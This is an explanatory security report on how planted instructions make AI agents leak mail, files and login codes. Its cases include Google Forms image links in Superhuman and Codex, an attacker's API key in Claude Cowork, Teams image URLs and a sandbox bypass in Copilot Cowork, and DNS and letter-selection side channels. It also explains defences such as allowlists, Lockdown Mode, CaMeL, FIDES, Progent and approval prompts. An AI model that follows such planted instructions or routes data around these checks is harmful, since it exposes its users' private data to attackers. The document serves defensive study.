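*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) gives some indirect evidence that ChatGPT now has useful protection. Researchers tried to make models leak confidential values through their tools. A model reached through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100% of trials, but ChatGPT leaked in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers couldn't see ChatGPT's internals, so they couldn't tell whether the address check or something else had stopped the attacks.

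Anthropic's Claude had a similar weakness in 2026. Its page-opening tool accepted addresses that the user had entered or a web search had returned, and blocked addresses that Claude had made up. But Ayush Paul found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website where Claude had to select one letter after another, supposedly to find the user's profile. Claude's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

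Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. It stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens, which fixed the problem but made ordinary browsing less convenient.

### Google Forms as a recipient

An allowlist would block both altered and fixed addresses on an attacker's own server, because that server isn't on the list. But the agent also couldn't use any other sites that aren't on the list, and someone has to keep the list up to date. OpenAI warns that a strict list can produce so many warnings that users click through them without thinking. Some permitted sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address may not be enough.

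A larger weakness is that an allowlist usually permits an entire website, and the attacker may be one of that website's users. For example, Superhuman, a mail app with an AI assistant, allowed the assistant's answers to load images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. The same domain hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a questionnaire.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes the attack:

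1. The attacker created a Google form. Google Forms can produce a link with the answers already filled in, and opening such a link can submit them.
2. The attacker sent the victim an email with instructions for the assistant. The victim didn't have to open it.
3. When the victim asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant put the contents of other emails into the form's link and included that link in its answer as an image.
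4. The victim's browser tried to load the image, which submitted the form. The attacker then read the emails among the form's responses.

A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and in other tests a single answer leaked the complete text of several. The permitted domain accepted long URLs with new content, so the attacker didn't need to spell out anything letter by letter.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed its first repair on Tuesday. It fixed related problems by 11 January 2026. PromptArmor published its findings the next day and praised Superhuman's response.

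The same route later worked against OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding agent but could by then sort a user's email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that one malicious message made Codex send out other emails through a Google form. These included security notifications, which might contain a login code or reset link. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published its findings on 21 May.

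OpenAI had described its address check for ChatGPT almost three months before that report. PromptArmor doesn't say why the check didn't protect Codex, but the case fits Rehberger's concern about new features that don't use the check.

### Claude Cowork and the attacker's API key

In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. It ran code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and let that machine contact only a few domains. One was Anthropic's API domain, which Cowork needed to use Claude.

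Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that address. The attacker hid instructions and an API key for their own Anthropic account in a document. The victim gave Cowork the document and asked it to analyse a folder of property files. Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded one of the files to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The network controls allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic, but the file ended up in the attacker's account.

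The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, PromptArmor got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in the same way.

Rehberger had described the upload route in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but hadn't fixed the problem. When Cowork launched, Anthropic advised users not to give it access to sensitive files.

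Anthropic later added a proxy, a program that intercepts network requests, inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic only if it includes that machine's session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function that a domain offers. An entry for Anthropic's API therefore doesn't limit whose account may receive a file, just as an OAuth scope for sending mail doesn't limit the recipient.

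### Choosing domains for an allowlist

Before adding a domain to the allowlist, an administrator should check whether an outsider could receive data there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) lists several common entries that fail this test. Anyone can create a public repository on GitHub or publish a package on npm. Entries that cover every subdomain of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud are also risky, because an attacker can rent space there. PromptArmor recommends allowing only the exact address the agent needs.

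Vendors don't always follow this advice in their default lists. According to Pluto Security, the default list for Cowork on Anthropic's business plans includes GitHub and npm, although administrators can change it.

Google's coding tool Antigravity had an even riskier default, which let its browser visit a service where anyone can create a web address and see every request sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how instructions on a web page could make Antigravity steal credentials from a developer's files. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, notes that the stolen data went out through that permitted service. In November 2025, Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

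Even a company's own domains can be unsafe. In 2023, Google allowed its Bard chatbot to load images only from Google domains, but one of those domains let customers run their own scripts, which could receive stolen data. In 2025, Salesforce's list of allowed domains still included one that the company had let expire. Researchers registered it and used it to collect customer information from Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from creating links to untrusted sites.

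### A Teams message to the user

Restricting the agent's own connections doesn't help if another program sends the data. In May 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated this with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can use a person's mail, files and Teams messages.

Copilot Cowork normally asked for approval before sending a message, but not when messaging its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an attacker could exploit this. The user uploaded a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, that they had found online. Hidden lines in the skill made the agent send the user a Teams message with images hosted on the attacker's server and data included in the image addresses. When the user opened Teams, it requested the images, and those requests sent the data to the attacker.

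That data consisted of pre-authenticated download links for the user's files, which anyone could use without signing in. A volume limit might stop an agent from sending a gigabyte of documents, but an attacker who gets a short link to each one can download them directly from Microsoft.

The attack worked in all five trials, and PromptArmor confirmed that it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7. It stole files in the demonstration, but an image address could carry a login code just as easily.

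PromptArmor described the problem as a risk in the product's design and didn't report a fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor suggested that administrators block file downloads in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. That would disable the download links, but users could no longer print the files, sync them or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

### Cutting off live connections

Under the strictest control, the agent has no live connection to the outside world while it has private data. Willison considers outbound access the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, because the agent can still read both the user's data and documents from strangers.

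OpenAI approximates this in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already saved. Opening a cached page sends no request to the website, so an attacker can't learn which page the agent chose, which closes the channel that ZombieAgent used.

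According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web, and code in its editing workspace, Canvas, can't access the network. Search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends the mode for people who handle sensitive data and says that most users don't need it.

Lockdown Mode leaves several gaps:

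- In organisations that manage their own workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps. Administrators have to decide which ones to allow.
- It doesn't affect Codex's network access.
- Users of personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.
- Planted instructions can still change ChatGPT's answers.

Connected apps are probably the most important gap in outbound traffic restrictions for mail and chat accounts. If an administrator lets ChatGPT post in Slack, for example, the agent may be able to post a code to a channel that another company can read. OpenAI therefore advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator is sure that an attacker couldn't see the result.

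Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules, which an attacker can't talk a model into ignoring. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect reliably against a determined attacker. OpenAI does check addresses by default, but it describes that system as one layer among several, which supports his point. Lockdown Mode has had at least one flaw, the page-preview leak that The Hacker News reported and OpenAI has since patched.

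An operator can also block network access from the sandbox where an agent runs code. Microsoft did this for Copilot Cowork, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a way around the block. A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and accepted a web address as the source of a file. A malicious script in a skill could give this service an address on the attacker's server.

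The server returned a file of commands, which the script ran inside the sandbox. The commands could search the user's Outlook mail, and the script sent the results back in the address of its next file request. Pressing the stop button didn't end the attack, because the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

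OpenAI's sandbox had failed in a similar way through DNS lookups and the shared package store. In each case, it had no ordinary internet connection but could still use a service that passed data across its boundary. To cut off the network, an operator has to restrict those services too.

### Why a company firewall misses the traffic

Blocking an attacker's site at the company firewall doesn't stop ChatGPT from opening it, because the request comes from OpenAI's servers, as it did in the ShadowLeak attack. Only the employee's encrypted connection to ChatGPT passes through the firewall, and it looks much the same whether the agent is summarising mail or leaking it.

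The company could block ChatGPT altogether. Otherwise, it has to rely on the vendor's protections and settings.

| Vendor | Network protections | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Address checks in ChatGPT, optional Lockdown Mode, and a domain allowlist for Codex | Lockdown Mode doesn't cover Codex |
| Anthropic | Domain allowlists for code execution, Claude Code and Cowork | The Cowork allowlist doesn't cover web search |
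| Google | A domain allowlist for Antigravity's browser | The 2025 default list included a service that could receive stolen data |
| Microsoft | A sandbox without direct network access for Copilot Cowork, and a block on SharePoint downloads | In May 2026, users couldn't require approval for messages that the agent sent to them |

When an agent runs on an employee's computer, the company's firewall can filter some of its traffic, but the company may still not see what the agent is doing. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which helps with investigations but doesn't let them monitor the agent live.

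Some requests leave from the vendor's servers even when the agent runs locally. Anthropic says Cowork's allowlist covers the pages Cowork fetches and the code it runs, but not web searches that the model provider carries out. Pluto Security recommends that administrators turn off web search unless they need it.

A search query is less risky than opening an attacker's page, because the query normally goes to a search company and the attacker can't read it. The results can still lead the agent to a malicious site. Since 29 May 2026, administrators have been able to restrict which sites Cowork fetches when it processes search results, according to PromptArmor.

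## Can the agent itself keep credentials away from outbound tools?

The software that runs an agent can stop a login code from reaching an outbound tool even after an attacker has fooled the model. It does this by recording where each piece of text came from and checking that record before every tool call. This technique, called information-flow control, prevents the agent from doing some of the tasks that people want a mail assistant for. Approval prompts, models that are harder to fool, and rules about tool calls are easier to add, but they don't offer the same guarantee.

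### Labelling the week's mail

The agent in the earlier example has two tools, one that reads mail and one that opens web pages. Under information-flow control, every piece of text the agent handles has two labels. One marks the text as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

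Text derived from two sources gets the stricter version of each label. It is untrusted if either source was, and only people who could read both sources may read it. For a text based on a bank's message and a newsletter, the permitted readers are

{user, bank} ∩ {user, publisher} = {user}

where ∩ keeps only the names that appear in both lists.

When the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the check works like this:

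1. The runtime labels the user's request as trusted.
2. The agent fetches forty messages. The connector labels each one untrusted and lists its sender and the user as readers.
3. The messages enter the model's context. The context is now untrusted, and only the user may read text derived from it.
4. The model asks to open a web address. The runtime can't tell which messages influenced the model, so it gives the address the same labels as the whole context.
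5. The runtime applies two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The permitted-reader rule allows a call only if everyone who will receive the data may read it. This call breaks both rules, so the runtime refuses it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that lets an outbound call proceed if it satisfies either rule. The check doesn't need to recognise the login code. If the model encodes the code, the encoded text inherits the code's labels, so encoding, which defeats a content filter, doesn't help the text pass the check.

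But the same check also blocks every newsletter link, because the labels apply to the whole context. The runtime can avoid this by handling each message separately, so that a link extracted from one newsletter keeps only that newsletter's labels. It can then distinguish the two traces in which the agent opened page 482913 on the same website, which OAuth could not distinguish.

| | Harmless trace | Leaking trace |
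|---|---|---|
| Where the address came from | The newsletter | The bank's message and a stranger's email |
| Who may read it | The user and the publisher | The user |
| Who receives it | The publisher's website | The publisher's website |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

This works only if the connector assigns the labels correctly and the developer has matched each publisher to its website. A stranger's email might still get the agent to open the stranger's own site, but the URL could contain only text the stranger wrote.

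### When the choice of call reveals the secret

A secret can also leak through the agent's choice of which call to make, even if it doesn't appear in any argument. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Suppose a plan opens one public page if a login code is even and another if it is odd. Neither address contains any of the code, and both were in the user's request, so they are labeled trusted and public. Yet whoever runs the pages learns whether the code is even.

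ZombieAgent and the later Claude leak also sent out information through the choice of address. Labels on the whole context could have stopped both. In each case, a model that had read the private data wrote or selected the address, so the address would have inherited the private label. Such leaks are harder to stop when a fixed program chooses the address, or when the secret determines only whether a call happens.

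A stricter system would label the choice as well as the address. Costa and colleagues decided against this because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call once the agent had read anything private. They settled for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that covers direct copying of data. Web browser designers have made a similar compromise.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves the stricter guarantee, noninterference, for a small programming language for describing agents. In that language, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the program treats as trusted. A mail agent with a guarantee this strict could not do many ordinary tasks.

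### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison's design has a privileged model that can call tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model that reads outside text but has no tools.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that DeepMind's researchers found in this design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes, so text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

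CaMeL closes the gap by tracking data as well as fixing the plan:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, called a capability, that lists its sources and permitted readers. Values derived from it inherit that record.
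5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their capabilities and either allows or denies the call.

In the two-tool example, the plan might be to find the newsletters, open their links and summarise everything for the user. A stranger's email can't add a step to this plan, but it could still make the quarantined model return a wrong link or a false summary. Whether the agent may open that link would then depend on the policy.

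The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving the exceptions.

CaMeL can't do a task whose steps are in the mail itself, such as "do everything on the list Alice sent me", because the privileged model writes the plan before the system opens Alice's email. This limit is deliberate, and Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from several companies and universities who recommend restricting agents with designs that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

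Researchers have since extended CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that work together. In its example, an attacker plants an instruction in a database, and the instruction reaches both the agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work. Both receive it in a tool's output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted data and keeps it from changing either agent's plan.

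*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has to include a branch for anything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper leaves out the data policies and reports that misleading content could then steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. Fixing the plan in advance therefore protects the agent's steps but not the data that passes through them.

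### FIDES tracks labels as it goes

FIDES, a Microsoft system built by Costa and colleagues, chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to what it finds. When a tool returns untrusted text, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model to summarise it, while keeping its own context trusted.

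The model can also open the variable and read the text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the runtime refuses many later calls.

FIDES offers a compromise for tasks that depend on an email's contents. If the user wants a calendar event for any meeting request, the quarantined model can answer yes or no to whether an email contains one. That answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to carry a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so one answer reveals little of it, but many answers could reveal much more.

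Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their test, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined these and rejected them. With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself to stop every attack.

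The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The workspace tasks involve mail, calendars and files.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

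On average across the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. Many of the lost tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, behavior that FIDES is meant to block. The required steps depended on retrieved data in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the workspace tasks, so a mail assistant may lose a smaller share of its tasks than the average.

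Some other failures came from model errors, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better still. The guarantee against attacks doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

The guarantee depends on trustworthy tools. A connector like postmark-mcp, which copied every email to its author, could still do so under FIDES because it receives the message after the check. The permitted-reader rule might have caught the Grok Bot's mistake if the labels had named Shane Mac as the only reader of his bank records. But a system that allows an action when it satisfies either rule could still allow such a post if nothing untrusted had influenced the agent.

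The developer of the runtime has to build all this in. Willison points out that such designs don't help users who combine tools themselves.

### Fewer questions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should include the approvals that ordinary agents need. GitHub Copilot, for example, asks for approval before most actions that change something, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy.

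Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

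Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of individual calls. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. This saves effort, but the agent will then trust everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked.

### Progent checks calls without tracking data

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

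In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first rule permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes permissions for those actions. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits more than another, finds that the proposal expands the agent's permissions, so it requires approval. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, a new rule limits messages to that name. This only narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.

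If a planted instruction then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs another expansion, which an approver can refuse.

Progent can therefore do some tasks that CaMeL can't, including Alice's list. But it doesn't record where a value came from, so a rule that allows any page on a newsletter's website would allow page 482913 whether the number came from the newsletter or the bank. A rule could list the newsletter's exact links instead, but a model that had read the stranger's email would have to write that rule.

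On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of useful work. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Refusing every expansion would make the agent safer but stop it from finishing tasks like Alice's.

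Progent's results depend heavily on the attack. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more than a quarter of the false mailbox faults got past it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that it doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. An image in an answer could therefore leak credentials despite Progent, unless the runtime treats loading the image as a tool call.

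### Removing data at the tool boundary

An agent can't leak a credential it never receives. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between the agent and the services it uses. The proxy checks each call before passing it on, then removes or masks protected data in the response before the model sees it. The data's owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's builder can reduce but not extend.

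The researchers, who work at the data company Redpanda, ran 3,621 trials with imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or whenever a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

With the proxy, the agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, but many of the requests they fulfilled without it had involved a leak. The share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points.

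Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected value that had never entered its context, and in another it used the number of records returned as a clue. These are also implicit flows, which Millstone and colleagues don't claim to prevent.

The proxy can reliably remove a database field marked "password", but most credentials in mail appear in ordinary text, where the researchers call masking "best effort".

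### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't track data may be able to limit what an agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three risky properties, and an agent working without supervision should have at most two of them in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, such as having a person approve its actions.

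Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot. The table shows the three ways to comply and what each would mean for a mail assistant.

| What the assistant gives up | How | What the user is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An assistant that ignores newsletters, customers and anyone new |
| Private data | It works in a test environment | No help with the user's own mail |
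| Free outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | An assistant that can search, summarise and draft |

Only the last version would suit most people. It covers much of what they want from a mail assistant, but it can't answer strangers on its own, and it shouldn't open whatever links arrive in the mail. Meta suggests limiting web requests to addresses from trusted sources. Meta also acknowledges that the rule works poorly for agents that run in the background, where nobody is available to approve anything.

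An agent may change configuration during a session if the change breaks the path of an attack. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the mailbox.

Willison, posting as simonw about *New prompt injection papers*, objected to Meta's diagram because it marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". He argued that an agent with no private data can still do damage, and that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Meta's researchers accepted the objection and revised the diagram, explaining that they had meant the rule as a minimum. The objection matters less for credential leaks, since an agent can't leak credentials it has no access to.

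### What an approval prompt has to show

Each of these systems sometimes has to ask the user. To judge an outbound call, the user needs to see the actual recipient, the exact data being sent and where it came from. "Open a newsletter article?" is not enough if the address ends in 482913, because the user can't tell an article number from a login code. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't alter. The runtime should also write the prompt, because a planted instruction could influence a description written by the model.

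Users may pay little attention to even a clear permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught fewer of these commands as sessions went on. Claude Code users in general approve 97% of permission requests.

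The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own mailbox. A high approval rate is partly reasonable because most requests are harmless, but users who have learned to expect this are poorly prepared for the rare harmful request.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to decide which commands may run, and it caught 89% of the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. The two results are compatible, since the classifier may recognise an obviously destructive command but be no better than the model at inferring what the user meant to allow.

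For mail, it therefore makes sense to ask rarely and only about calls that break a policy.

### Resistant models and detectors

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and use detectors to look for them in incoming text. Neither method needs labels or takes away tools, but either can miss an attack.

Willison objects that a detector that catches 95% of attacks has a "failing grade" in security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

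1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 emails and a 90% chance in 45. If *p* is 1%, reaching those chances takes about 69 and 230 emails. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real ones aren't. An attacker can learn from failures, which may make later emails more effective.

Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others defeated a combination of two training-based defences in every attempt, and 12 other defences with similar ease. In Shi and colleagues' tests, three detectors missed many attacks and flagged harmless text.

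Recent models are much harder to fool. Willison's *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 but failed to make it reveal a secret. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts failed against newer Claude models running auto mode.

Although all 720 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence) if the attempts were independent. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4%. The tests also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In August 2026, Rehberger reported that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time.

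One reason for the remaining failures may be that models judge text partly by its style. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which planted text imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording the text so it no longer resembled that reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen little difference between the two versions.

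Defenders of these methods reply that an attack has to get through every layer, which is why Meta recommends combining defences. Shi and colleagues' results offer a rough test of how much a second layer adds. With GPT-4o, Progent let through about one-fortieth of the attacks that succeeded without it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 alone succeeded 6.8% of the time, so if the two layers failed independently, adding Progent should have cut that to about 0.2%, but the measured rate was 0.5%.

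The second layer helped a great deal, but less than it would have if the two layers failed independently, probably because the attacks that fool a resistant model are also harder for Progent to stop. Such layers help a mailbox owner a lot against crude mass emails, but less against an attacker who has targeted them personally. Targeted owners therefore have more reason to want a check that doesn't depend on the email's wording.
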